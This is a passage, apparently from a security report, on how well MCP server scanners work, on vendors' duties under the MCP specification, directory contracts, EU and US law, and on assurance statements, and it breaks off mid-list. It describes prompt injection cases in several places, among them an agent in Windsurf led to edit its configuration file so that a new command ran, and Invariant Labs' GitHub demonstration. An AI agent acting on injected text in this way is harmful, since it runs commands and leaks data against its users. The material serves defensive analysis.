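The simplest scanners use pattern rules, which search for particular words or code. These rules are fast and always give the same result for the same input. They work well when the text itself is the flaw, as with a dependency that has no version limit, but badly when the danger depends on what the program does with a value, so their precision in Kraishan's registry census ranged from 17% to 93%. An, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *FlowGuard* that a rule that looks for leaked keys can also flag a placeholder in an example file. For tool descriptions, *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026) found that trained classifiers outperformed keyword rules, because no single feature separated harmful descriptions from harmless ones.

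Other scanners use a language model to assess a tool's definition or code. The model can detect a false rule worded like company policy, even if the rule contains no suspicious keywords. But it may also flag a file-deletion tool simply because deleting files is dangerous. If it's given only the description, it can't detect that the code does something else.

Cisco has added a code analysis for such cases. It traces how data moves from a tool's parameters through the program, then has a model compare this behaviour with the tool's documentation. Cisco says this would have caught an email tool that secretly sends blind copies, as `postmark-mcp` did. That is plausible, but the examples in Cisco's documentation scan Python files, and `postmark-mcp` was a JavaScript package.

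Dynamic tests call the server's tools and observe the effects. For example, a scanner can ask a file tool for a harmless file outside the permitted folder. If the tool returns the file, the flaw is real, but if it refuses, the scanner may not have found the right input. FlowGuard, by An and colleagues, combines dynamic tests with a model's analysis of tool definitions and results. In their own tests, its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate and has a maximum of 1, was 0.879 for command injection and 0.942 for file access.

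### Tests on servers with known flaws

*VIPER-MCP* (2026) compares three scanners on 130 vulnerable servers and on 130 in which two experts had found no exploitable flaw of the same kind. The flaws let an outsider's input reach a dangerous operation, such as a system command, without a proper check:

| Scanner | Vulnerable servers detected | Sound servers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 35 (26.9%) | 32 (24.6%) |
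| MCPSafetyScanner | 47 (36.2%) | 56 (43.1%) |
| VIPER-MCP | 120 (92.3%) | 0 (0%) |

Cisco's scanner flagged flawed and sound servers almost equally often, and MCPSafetyScanner flagged the sound ones more often. The comparison puts Cisco's scanner at a disadvantage because it used the scanner's assessment of descriptions and metadata, where such flaws rarely show. It also favors VIPER-MCP, the paper's own program, which had originally discovered 67 of the 130 flaws. If VIPER-MCP found all of those again, it detected 53 of the other 63, or 84%, still far ahead of the other two.

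Scanners do no better on malicious servers. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested only the pattern rules in Cisco's scanner, on servers that the researchers had tampered with. The rules detected 15.9% of the tampered cases and raised false alarms in 16.3% of the others, so a flag did not help identify tampering. They missed reworded instructions and attacks that changed only the code. In *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), Invariant Labs' mcp-scan detected 4 of 120 malicious servers built for the test, and all four had poisoned descriptions.

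### MCPZoo and the 96.89% figure

*Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners on MCPZoo, a much larger collection of 64,611 unique servers. More than 37,288 of them run well enough for dynamic tests. Getting so many to run was hard because each project needs its own libraries and settings. The researchers used AI agents that worked out what a server needed, tried to build it, read the error messages and made repairs.

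Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) built the first release of *MCPZoo* from eight public catalogues. They removed copies by comparing the text of configuration and code files, and counted a server as running only if it started and returned its list of tools. Passing this test doesn't show that every tool works, because a server that connects to another service may also need an account with that service.

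Existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky. When Chen and colleagues checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct. The scanners also contradicted one another.

Most of the flagged servers could still have had a real flaw, because one server can have several alerts and only one has to be correct. If a server has three alerts and each has an independent 45% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.55³, or about 83%. The correct alert may concern something minor, though. The larger problem is that a label that fits nearly every server doesn't help anyone choose between them.

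Two studies compared security scanners on ClawHub, which lists skills for the agent OpenClaw, not MCP servers. According to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), at least one of three scanners flagged 35,600 entries, but all three flagged only 468. The scanners look for different things, so high agreement was unlikely. Even combined, scanners miss problems. *After the Party* (2026) checked three scanners against a reference set of 276 cases and found that about 24% by weight of the cases none of them flagged should have been flagged.

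### How many flagged flaws survive review?

Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, describe a search by the security company Trend Micro through the source code of about 19,000 MCP server projects. AI agents did most of the work, and people checked the last step:

| Step | Reported vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| A Gemini agent reads the source code | 17,558 |
| A second Gemini agent removes obvious inventions | Just over 15,000 |
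| The researchers draw a random sample | 2,287 |
| A Claude Haiku 4.5 agent checks the sample | 438 |
| People review what is left | 93 |

People therefore confirmed 21.2% of the reports that had passed all the AI checks, and 4.1% of the sample. In more than half of the 438 reports, the agent had ignored the context. For example, it might warn that an attacker could write to a database through a tool that already allowed writing. It also sometimes reported missing logins, even though the researchers had told it not to.

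The 4.1% is a share of reports, but Oliveira and Fiser apply it to all 19,000 projects and estimate that about 770 are vulnerable, with a range of 600 to 1,650. Applied to the roughly 15,000 reports left after the second step, it gives about 610 vulnerabilities. Some projects have several, so these vulnerabilities affect at most about 3% of projects. An unknown number of other projects have flaws that the agents missed.

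### What the confirmed vulnerabilities look like

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) started with 119 CVE records that mention MCP and kept 24. Most of the others used the abbreviation for something else, such as a chip component. Of the 24 vulnerabilities, 11 were in servers, 8 in clients and 5 in software development kits. Insufficient input checking contributed to 18. Three of the critical ones were in Anthropic's own server for the version-control program Git, so even a well-known vendor's code can have serious flaws.

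Twenty-one of the 24 were rated high or critical in severity, but this is weak evidence about the typical flaw because people are more likely to report serious ones. The dataset stops in February 2026 and is far from complete. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* also searched project advisories and discussions on GitHub, and counted 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. *VIPER-MCP* scanned 39,884 projects and confirmed another 106 vulnerabilities that nobody had reported.

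Most of the server flaws in He and colleagues' dataset come from how code handles input. A scanner that reads only tool definitions is unlikely to find them, however good its rules or model.

### What "risky" and "clean" mean

Suppose that 40 of 1,000 servers (4%) have a serious flaw. The table shows what happens with the rates measured for Cisco's scanner in the VIPER-MCP test, and with a much better imaginary scanner that detects 90% of flawed servers and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones:

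| | Cisco's measured rates | Imaginary scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed servers labelled "risky" | 11 | 36 |
| Sound servers labelled "risky" | 236 | 48 |
| Flawed servers labelled "clean" | 29 | 4 |
| Sound servers labelled "clean" | 724 | 912 |
| Chance that a "risky" server is flawed | 4.4% | 43% |
| Chance that a "clean" server is flawed | 3.9% | 0.4% |

Before the scan, any server had a 4% chance of being flawed. At Cisco's measured rates, the label hardly changes that chance. A "clean" label from the better scanner cuts it to about a tenth of what it was. That scanner's "risky" label is still wrong more often than right, because sound servers outnumber flawed ones 24 to 1.

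Malicious servers are probably much rarer than careless ones. If one server in 1,000 is malicious, and the better scanner detects them at the same rates, only about one in 57 of the servers it flags will be malicious.

### How a score hides what the scanner knows

A score combines many findings into a number or grade. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) analysed 222 server projects and found at least one weakness in 86% of them. It uses two public databases to rate each type of weakness by how likely attackers are to exploit it and how much harm it usually does, then combines these ratings with the number of times the weakness appears in the project.

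Most projects received a risk score of "High" or "Very High". But the databases describe a type of weakness in software generally, and the score doesn't account for whether an outsider can reach the particular flaw.

Tim Schipper runs MCP Observatory, a catalogue that grades servers. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) reports that the catalogue puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band, a very different result from the 96.89% in MCPZoo. The catalogue had 45,525 safety findings in September 2026, and more than half were for a single code pattern of the lowest severity.

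Schipper mainly objects that dashboards show the same green mark whether a scanner found no problems or never checked. MCP Observatory would have given an A or B to 1,944 servers whose source code it had never examined. It labels these "insufficient evidence" instead. It also marks whether each signal comes from a verifiable record, a claim in another catalogue or a guess based on a pattern. Other catalogues could adopt both practices with little effort.

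### What a scan before listing can't show

A tool can behave well during a test and badly later, because its code might check the date, the caller's account or the number of earlier calls. The signed tool that Aun and colleagues tested leaked documents from previous calls, so a test with a single document would have found nothing. If a tool misbehaves at random in one call in 1,000, 100 test calls have less than a 10% chance of catching it. A reviewer who reads the source code can find these conditions in the code, unless the program downloads the harmful part after the scan.

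Even a correct result applies only to the version the scanner examined. The servers in MCP Observatory together published an average of 3,657 releases a day in the month to 6 September 2026. Schipper counted 20,417 stale grades and 43,583 current ones.

Cisco recommends its other methods for servers whose source code isn't available, which includes most remote ones. Those methods would miss a weather server that secretly sells its users' locations. An operator can also recognise a scanner by its network address or test account and treat it differently from customers.

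### Why scan at all?

Schipper still thinks scanners are worth running. Some mistakes are easy to find and fix, such as a password left in the source code or a library with a known vulnerability. A vendor who scans each release can correct these before anyone installs it.

Scans can also direct human reviewers to the most likely problems. In Trend Micro's sweep, people read 438 reports to find 93 real flaws, or about five reports per flaw. Without the last check by an AI agent, they would have read up to 25 per flaw. But nobody reviewed the 1,849 reports that the agent discarded, and Oliveira and Fiser allow that it may have missed 40% of the real flaws.

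Computer time isn't much of an obstacle to scanning the whole official registry. VIPER-MCP took about 15 minutes per server, so 100 machines could scan the registry's 23,700 servers in under three days if all the source code were available.

Blocking servers automatically is harder to defend. At the rates measured for Cisco's scanner, a directory that blocked every flagged server would reject a quarter of the sound ones and still accept most of the flawed ones. A person should review the flagged code or definition before the directory blocks a server. The directory can safely block a server without that review when the finding needs no judgement, such as when OSV already lists the package version as malicious.

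## What do the specification, contracts and the law require of vendors?

Vendors have duties under the MCP specification, contracts and the law, and different people can enforce each. A scan can find a flaw, but it doesn't show whether the vendor had promised to avoid it or who can make the vendor fix it.

### Four duties for servers

Under the Model Context Protocol specification, servers "must" validate all tool inputs, implement proper access controls, limit the rate of calls and sanitize outputs. The specification only recommends measures for clients, which "should" ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the inputs before sending them, validate results, set timeouts and keep a log. A client that has a reason to skip the confirmations can therefore still follow the specification.

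This division is strange because the host has most of the means of containing an attack. One likely reason for it is that hosts vary so much. For example, an agent that runs overnight has no user there to confirm anything.

The server duties are firm but vague, so an outsider can test only part of each:

| Duty | What a test can show | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Validate inputs | The tool rejects text where it needs a number | Which well-formed inputs are dangerous |
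| Control access | A request without a token gets an error | Whether one customer can ever reach another's data |
| Limit call rates | The server refuses calls after a burst | How many calls are too many |
| Sanitize outputs | The server removes invisible characters | What to do about readable instructions |

The specification's guidance on tool design makes the second duty more concrete. Since the July revision removed sessions, a shopping server, for example, has to give the agent an ID for the user's basket, which the agent sends with each later call. The server should check on every call that the caller may use that basket, because otherwise anyone who learned the ID could change the order. This guidance isn't formally binding, but a server that ignored it would hardly have "proper" access controls.

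### What conformance tests cover

The MCP project has a suite of conformance tests, which send messages to an implementation and check its responses. Under SEP-2484, a proposal that changes protocol behaviour the other side of a connection can detect, such as messages or error codes, can't become final until the suite includes a test for the change. A separate file must list every "must" and "should" in the proposal, with either a test or a reason for not testing it. An implementation that fails a test for a "should" gets only a warning.

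Some of the tests simulate attacks, according to a talk by Carleton (2026), a core maintainer of the protocol. But SEP-2484 exempts security advice about hardening an implementation, and it doesn't apply to requirements that were final before it took effect. The four server duties date from the first version of the specification, so SEP-2484 doesn't require tests for them.

The test results have consequences only for software development kits (SDKs). Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* requires a kit to pass 100% of the tests for the top tier and 80% for the second. Maintainers of top-tier kits must also fix critical bugs, including serious vulnerabilities, within seven days. A top-tier kit can lose that status if any test fails continuously for four weeks.

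A vendor who uses a top-tier kit can expect it to format messages correctly, but the vendor still writes the tools. Vendors may run the test suite on their own servers, and some publish the results. *Conformance evidence*, for example, accompanies a package in Hex, a registry for the Elixir programming language. It gives the exact version of the suite so that others can repeat the run, and it describes the result as evidence, "not certification".

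Nobody can sue a vendor merely for breaking a "must" in the specification, because it is neither a law nor a contract. Its requirements can gain force indirectly if a directory includes them in its terms. A customer could also cite the specification as a description of normal practice in a dispute over whether a vendor took reasonable care.

### OX Security and the launch command

In April 2026, OX Security started a public dispute over which party should check the commands used to start local MCP servers. The host gives the command to the software kit, which passes it to the operating system without checking that it starts an MCP server. If somebody supplies a different command, it runs before the connection fails.

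OX's researchers first noticed this in GPT Researcher, a program that let users configure a local server through a web page. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, anyone who could reach that page could run commands on the machine behind it. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes similar flaws in nine other products. The researchers also ran commands on six live commercial platforms.

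The headline figures are less informative. The 150 million downloads include copies in programs that never accept a command from outside. The 200,000 figure is an estimate. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that sides with OX, reports that OX confirmed 7,374 public servers as vulnerable.

OX asked Anthropic to change the software kits to run only commands from an approved list, or only servers described in a manifest (a file that specifies in advance what to run). Anthropic declined. It told OX in January that the design was "a secure default", and later that the attack required the user's explicit permission. LangChain replied that application developers must check input from untrusted sources, and Cursor replied that users have to accept any change to its configuration file.

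Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* sets out the maintainers' general position that the software kit doesn't try to protect a host and a local server from each other, because a malicious server can already run any code once the host has started it. The connection between them "is not a sandbox", and anyone who wants to run a server with fewer rights has to set up the isolation.

The maintainers are right about a user who deliberately installs a local server. The launch command exists to run a program, and the kit can't distinguish a good program from a bad one. An approved list helps less than OX suggests, because common launchers such as `npx` will download and run almost any package. OX itself found that attackers could bypass the approved list in one product, Upsonic, through the arguments to `npx` and `npm`.

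But Anthropic's appeal to user permission fails in other cases. A website's owner doesn't give permission when a stranger types a command into a form. bdtechtalks explains in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that a prompt injection could get the agent in the code editor Windsurf to edit the configuration file, and the editor then ran the new command without asking. The makers of those products had a duty to their users to check such commands. OX also listed Cursor and several other editors as vulnerable, but only the attack on Windsurf required no action from the user.

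OX argues that tens of thousands of developers, most of them not security engineers, can't each be expected to discover this risk. That is a good argument for a safer default, such as a kit that won't start anything until the developer has listed the permitted commands in the code. Developers could still permit unsafe commands, but they would have to decide which ones to allow. ITPro reports that Anthropic responded by updating its security guidance to urge caution with local connections. By OX's count in April, three of the ten products had a fix.

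None of this makes an honest vendor of a local server responsible for the launch check. The vendor's role is to publish the exact launch command so that users and hosts can compare it with what is about to run.

### Promises to the directories

A vendor whose server is in a selected directory has a contract with the directory's owner. Anthropic doesn't negotiate individual agreements for standard listings, so every vendor accepts the same terms. The main source on the other side is OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025), which still refers to listed connectors as apps. Both companies also incorporate their directory rules into the contract:

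| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Information given to Anthropic is correct and current; descriptions match what tools do | Published information is correct and current; results should be accurate and relevant |
| Use of data | Only what the tool needs; no extra conversation data, even for logs | Only to answer the request or obey the law; no health records or payment card data |
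| Security | Keep to the directory's standards; investigate vulnerability reports with reasonable care | "Reasonable and appropriate" measures |
| Notice of incidents | A channel for receiving reports; no stated duty to report a breach | Prompt notice to OpenAI of vulnerabilities and breaches |
| Losses | Vendor covers claims against Anthropic | Vendor covers claims against OpenAI |

If the storage company from the earlier examples discovered that someone had stolen its users' tokens, OpenAI's terms would require it to tell OpenAI promptly. Anthropic's directory terms would require it to investigate a report of the flaw that the thief exploited, but not to tell Anthropic about the theft. Neither contract sets a deadline in hours or requires the vendor to tell users.

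Anthropic and OpenAI set some rules that are stricter than the specification. Anthropic requires secure OAuth for remote servers that need a login, and reasonably current dependencies in local ones. A vendor that freezes every library to keep its local server unchanged must therefore still update them from time to time. Anthropic's connector guidance also requires connectors for finance, law, medicine and insurance to get the user's explicit confirmation before irreversible or high-consequence actions. OpenAI forbids tools that ask for passwords or keys, and requires tools to leave internal details such as session IDs out of their results unless the request needs them.

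Both companies can enforce these requirements by removing a server from their directory, which they may do at any time and for any reason. They may also test the server, but neither accepts a duty to monitor it. Neither contract states a limit on the vendor's promise to cover claims, while OpenAI limits its own total liability to the vendor to $100.

Users aren't parties to these contracts, and neither contract expressly gives them a right to enforce it. OpenAI's terms for users include the sentence "You agree that you use Apps at your own risk", as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms. A user who loses data because a vendor broke its promise to OpenAI would therefore have to rely on the vendor's own terms of service or on the law.

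OpenAI's developer terms also cover servers outside the directory that somebody connects by creating a custom connector in ChatGPT's developer mode. The person who creates the connector accepts the terms. An employee who connects another company's server this way seems to promise OpenAI, on the employer's behalf, that the server is lawful and safe, which few employees could know.

### "As is" licences and commercial agreements

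Most open-source packages are licensed without any promise of quality. The MIT License, one of the most common, provides software "as is", without a warranty of any kind, and excludes the authors' liability for damage. The Apache License 2.0 is similar, but it expressly allows anyone who passes the software on to sell their own warranty. A company can therefore buy a warranty for a free server from a third party, even if the author doesn't offer one.

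These terms are fair when someone gives code away, because they let the author publish a useful server without risking a lawsuit over each bug. They don't excuse deliberate harm, because criminal law and data protection law apply regardless of the licence. An "as is" licence would not have made the hidden copying of emails by `postmark-mcp` lawful.

A commercial agreement, unlike an open-source licence, usually commits the vendor to a level of availability, a deadline for reporting breaches, and compensation up to a limit, often a year's fees. If the vendor handles personal data for a customer in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a contract that obliges the vendor to follow the customer's instructions, protect the data and report breaches without undue delay.

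Large customers can demand more. OpenAI requires its own suppliers to verify their employees' identities, to have them sign confidentiality agreements and to let OpenAI run security checks on them. Its terms for connector developers contain nothing as detailed. They also state that neither side processes personal data on behalf of the other, so OpenAI doesn't supervise the vendor as a customer supervises a data processor.

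A customer's existing agreement for a vendor's product may not cover the vendor's MCP server. Vendors often release new features as previews, for which they don't commit to any level of availability and accept much less liability. The customer has to check whether the agreement names the server, and whether the deadline for reporting a breach applies to data that an agent sent to the server.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

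The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU regulation on the security of hardware and software that connects to other devices or networks. It applies to products that companies supply commercially on the EU market, even if those companies are based elsewhere. National market surveillance authorities enforce it and can order a product off the market. Fines for the most serious breaches reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

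Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The rule also covers products that were already on the market before that date. If a company that sells a local MCP server learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that attackers are using a flaw in it, the company must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the company must also inform affected users.

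The main duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess risks, supply products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and choose secure default settings. They must list at least the product's direct dependencies and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Where technically feasible, those updates must be separate from new features. This would let users who pin their servers accept a fix without also accepting new tools. A product that went on sale before that date has to meet these duties only if the manufacturer later modifies it substantially.

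The Act's rules for manufacturers don't cover free and open-source software that its maker doesn't monetise, even if the maker accepts donations without aiming for a profit. Charging for the software, or using it to bring customers to a paid service, can bring it under those rules. A design company's free local server probably counts as commercial if it exists to make the company's subscriptions more useful. Foundations and companies that systematically support open-source projects for commercial use have lighter duties and don't face fines.

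Remote servers are harder to classify. The Act covers remote processing that the manufacturer designs or is responsible for, if the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it. If a desktop program sends documents to its maker's MCP server, for example, the Act would cover that server. It probably doesn't cover a connector offered only as a web service and not as part of a product. Other EU rules cover many cloud providers.

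The Mittwald breach shows how the distinction affects reporting duties. If the flaw had been in a program that Mittwald sold to customers, the 24-hour period would have begun when the company learned that someone was exploiting the flaw. For a server that Mittwald only ran as a service, the company's reporting duties would come mainly from data protection law and the rules for digital infrastructure.

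### Who pays for damage?

The new EU Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation from the maker of a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. Injured people enforce it themselves, in national courts.

The directive expressly treats software as a product, including software used over the internet, so it can cover a remote connector that the Cyber Resilience Act leaves out. Like that Act, it exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into its own commercial product can be liable for the software's defects.

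Contract terms can't remove this liability to the injured person, so an "as is" clause won't protect the maker of a commercial product from it. An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the maker's liability either, if a defect in the product contributed to the damage. A maker also can't avoid liability by showing that the product was safe when it first went on sale, if a later update under the maker's control caused the defect.

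But the directive covers only death, injury, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. If a faulty file server deletes someone's family photos, the loss could qualify. A leak of their emails doesn't qualify by itself, although they may have a claim under the GDPR. A company can't use the directive to recover its own losses. The directive therefore doesn't cover most of the harm from attacks on MCP servers so far, such as stolen keys and leaked business documents.

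### Written agreements under the AI Act

Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk AI system and anyone who supplies tools, services or components for it to have a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply with the Act. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness.

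Suppose a company sells an agent that ranks job applicants, and the agent gets their CVs through another firm's connector. If the connector counts as a tool used in the system, the two firms need an agreement. The agreement might require the connector's vendor to explain how the connector selects and shortens CVs, and to announce changes to its tool definitions. Standard directory terms wouldn't be enough, because the company selling the agent isn't a party to them.

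The rule doesn't apply to suppliers who make tools publicly available under a free and open-source licence. Under Recital 103 of the Act, suppliers shouldn't benefit from this exception if they charge for the component or otherwise make money from it, such as through paid support. The exception covers only what the supplier releases, so a company that publishes its wrapper's code but keeps the service behind it private couldn't safely rely on the exception for the whole connector.

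These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments the EU agreed in 2026 postpone them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in already regulated products such as medical devices. A supplier has time to prepare an agreement, but a customer building such a system now will probably ask for one before those dates.

### Deceptive security claims in the United States

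The United States has no general equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act. The main US rule for a vendor's security claims is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

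The FTC has applied this to precise technical claims. It alleged that Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption while keeping keys that could let the company access customers' meetings. A settlement made final in 2021 required Zoom to set up a security programme and submit to outside assessments.

The FTC's case against Workado is more relevant to vendors' claims about filters. Workado advertised its program for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found that the program was 53% accurate on general text, because its developers had trained it only on academic writing. The 2025 order bars the company from making such claims without reliable evidence. A vendor takes a similar risk if it advertises that a filter stops 99% of prompt injections but tested the filter on attacks unlike the ones its customers face.

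The same reasoning applies to a vendor who calls a tool "read-only" when it can delete files, or who promises never to store requests but keeps them in its logs. A vendor could also mislead customers by advertising Anthropic's "Verified" label as proof of a security audit, which Anthropic says it is not. Both directories' terms also forbid vendors from implying an endorsement without permission.

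Only the FTC can enforce Section 5. For a first deceptive claim, it usually gets an order to stop, and it can seek fines if the company later breaks that order. Most states have similar laws, many of which let customers sue. Rules against deception do little to bind a vendor that makes few promises, although the FTC can also treat very poor security as unfair.

### Three vendors compared

Suppose a hobbyist publishes a free weather server under the MIT License. The storage company runs a remote connector for paying customers and lists it with Anthropic and OpenAI. A small firm sells subscriptions to a local server that works with another company's notes service.

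| | Hobbyist's package | Storage company's connector | Paid wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Same duties for all three; nobody enforces them directly | Directories enforce parts | No direct enforcement |
| Directory terms | None, if unlisted | Anthropic's and OpenAI's | Usually none, because both exclude most unofficial connectors |
| Promise to users | "As is" | Customer agreement, if it includes the connector | The firm's own terms |
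| Cyber Resilience Act | Outside | Probably outside, unless part of a product | Covers the local server, not the notes service |
| Product Liability Directive | Outside | Covered | Covered |
| US deception law | Unlikely to matter | Applies | Applies |

If the hobbyist starts selling a hosted version, the free package may become part of a commercial activity, which can change the hobbyist's legal position even if the code stays the same. If a software company builds the package into its own product, the company has to check the package under the Cyber Resilience Act and can be liable for defects in it. The company's use of the package doesn't give the hobbyist those duties.

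The storage company has made the most promises, but mainly to other companies. Its paying customers are better protected than its free users, who may have only the general terms of service and the law to rely on.

The wrapper firm has the least control over what it sells. It can promise to repair its own server, but it can't promise that the server will keep working if the notes service changes. It also has to follow the notes company's rules for developers. Its most obvious legal risk in the United States is its name, because the firm could face a deception claim if customers reasonably believe the notes company made the server, even if the code is sound.

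### Responsibility for injected text

All these rules are unclear about who is responsible when a non-malicious server relays text that steers the model. No court appears to have decided the question, and the arguments differ under each rule.

OpenAI's contract is the strictest as written. The vendor warrants that its app's responses comply with the terms, which forbid responses that "pose a security vulnerability or threat", with no exception for text that a stranger wrote. Read literally, the storage company breaks the contract whenever it returns a shared document that contains an attack, and it must cover the resulting claims against OpenAI. The storage company could reply that the text is harmless until a model follows it, and that OpenAI chose the model. Since no vendor can guarantee that relayed text won't steer a model, a literal reading would put nearly every vendor of a mail or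 document connector at risk of breaching the contract.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, much depends on which product has the vulnerability. In Invariant Labs' GitHub demonstration, the server only returned an issue the user had asked for, so a regulator could reasonably look first at the host, which allowed the harmful call. The case against the server would be stronger if it had passed on hidden characters that the vendor's own website removes, because the vendor could have prevented that with a simple rule.

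A claim under the Product Liability Directive would raise a similar problem. Suppose an agent reads a malicious message through a mail connector and then deletes the user's photos. Courts must consider how a product foreseeably works with other products, so the user could argue that the connector's maker knew a model would read the message. The maker could answer that the directive doesn't treat information as a product, and that the connector delivered the message correctly. The user might have a better claim against the host's maker, because the host allowed the deletion without asking the user.

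Deception law avoids most of this difficulty because it concerns what the vendor told customers. If a vendor advertises that its server's results can't contain prompt injection, the FTC could test that claim against the server's output, regardless of who is responsible for what the model did next.

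## What could a vendor's assurance statement say?

A vendor that advertised injection-free results would have trouble defending the claim to its customers and the FTC. It could instead publish an assurance statement, a list of specific claims about the server, each backed by evidence that someone else can check. The MCP specification doesn't define such a document, but other industries have used this method for decades.

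### How an assurance argument works

Operators of nuclear plants and makers of aircraft write safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. The author must explain why good practices lead to a safe result, not just list them.

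The method also works for a single claim. Suppose a vendor claims that its search tool can't change any records. Its evidence is that the tool's database account has read-only rights. This supports the claim because the database will reject any change the tool's code attempts. The assumption is that the tool has no other account. The remaining risk is that an administrator may later give the account more rights.

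A hundred test searches that changed nothing would be weaker evidence, since the code might behave differently on the next search. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2024) explains that confidence in a claim depends on both the evidence and the reason for accepting that evidence.

Claims also go out of date. The public inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster called for safety cases that operators would update regularly and after any major change. Because software for agents changes much faster than an oil platform, *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) recommends tracking the events that would invalidate an argument. For an MCP server, this means giving each claim an expiry date and naming the changes that would invalidate it sooner.

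Critics object that safety cases can give a false sense of security, because good ones are hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that little empirical evidence shows safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. A long assurance statement that nobody checks could likewise make customers less careful.

### A statement for an issue tracker

Suppose an invented company, Fernhill, sells an issue tracker with an MCP server. The server has four tools: `search_issues`, `get_issue`, `add_comment` and `close_issue`. Customers can connect to the server that Fernhill runs or run the same software themselves from a container image. Some projects are public, so anyone can report a bug in them. Fernhill's statement might look like this:

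| Claim | Evidence | Who can check | Expires | What stays with the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher identity: Fernhill runs the server and makes the tracker behind it | DNS record; server address on Fernhill's domain | Anyone | After 90 days, or when the domain or company changes hands | Making sure the domain belongs to the company it has in mind |
| Release integrity: image 3.2 comes from a named commit and a fixed set of dependencies | Digest, provenance attestation and lock file | Anyone with the image | At the next release, or when a serious flaw turns up in a dependency | Running that exact image; judging whether the code is safe |
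| Definition changes: customers get 14 days' notice, except for urgent security fixes | Dated public log of complete definitions | Any customer, by comparing the log with the server's list | At the first unannounced difference | Reading the notices; code changes behind the same definitions |
| Side effects: searching and reading change no issues; a comment also goes by email to the issue's followers; closing is reversible | Read-only database account for the first two tools; before-and-after tests | Customers, in a test project; an auditor, for the account | At each release | Choosing which tools to enable and which calls need approval |
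| Token handling: the server accepts only its own tokens, which last an hour, and logs none | Tests with expired and foreign tokens; inspection of logs | Customers, for rejected tokens; an auditor, for logs | After 12 months, or when the login system changes | Granting narrow scopes; removing former employees |
| Origin labels: all text from outside the customer's project has a label | Tests with text from each kind of author | Customers, in a test project | When Fernhill adds a tool or field | Using a host that acts on the labels |
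| Incident reports: affected customers hear within 48 hours of Fernhill confirming a breach | Contract; records of drills | Customers, for the contract; an auditor, for the drills | When the contract ends | Revoking tokens; breaches that Fernhill hasn't noticed |

The release claim covers only the container image, not the server that Fernhill runs, and Fernhill should state this next to the claim.

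The claim about comments shows why "read" and "write" are too coarse for describing side effects. If an issue's followers include outsiders, `add_comment` sends them whatever the agent writes. A customer who knew only that the tool adds a comment could easily miss that it can also send data outside the company.

Fernhill promises to report an incident within 48 hours of confirming a breach. In the Mittwald case, the attacker went undetected for eight days. With a similar delay, Fernhill could keep its promise and still not tell a customer about a theft until ten days after it began.

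### From an impossible claim to a testable one

Fernhill can't truthfully claim that its output never contains instructions, because even an ordinary bug report does ("restart the app and press Save twice"). The claim becomes testable if Fernhill describes where the text came from instead of what it means:

> Every title, description, comment and file name written by someone outside the customer's project has the label "outside author" in results and error messages.

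*Unsafe by Flow* (2026) takes a similar approach to MCP security, examining how data crosses the boundary between server and host, including outside content that reaches the host through tool output.

To test the new claim, a customer creates an outsider's account and puts a unique code word in each of the four places where outsiders can write. The customer then calls each tool, once successfully and once so that it fails, and looks for the code word in the reply. This takes:

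4 places × 4 tools × 2 outcomes = 32 tests

A single unlabelled code word disproves the claim. If Fernhill's code assigns labels by author, the wording of the text doesn't affect the label, so a harmless code word tests the same mechanism as a carefully written attack.

Some risk remains even if the server passes all 32 tests. Outsiders may be able to write in a place the customer overlooked, such as their own display names. Text that an employee copies from a stranger counts as the employee's, as it does with GitHub's filter. The model may also still follow instructions in text that is correctly labeled.

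### How a deployer's safety case could use the claim

Suppose one of Fernhill's customers wants to show that a stranger's bug report can't make its support agent publish private data. Its argument could have three steps:

1. Fernhill labels text from outsiders.
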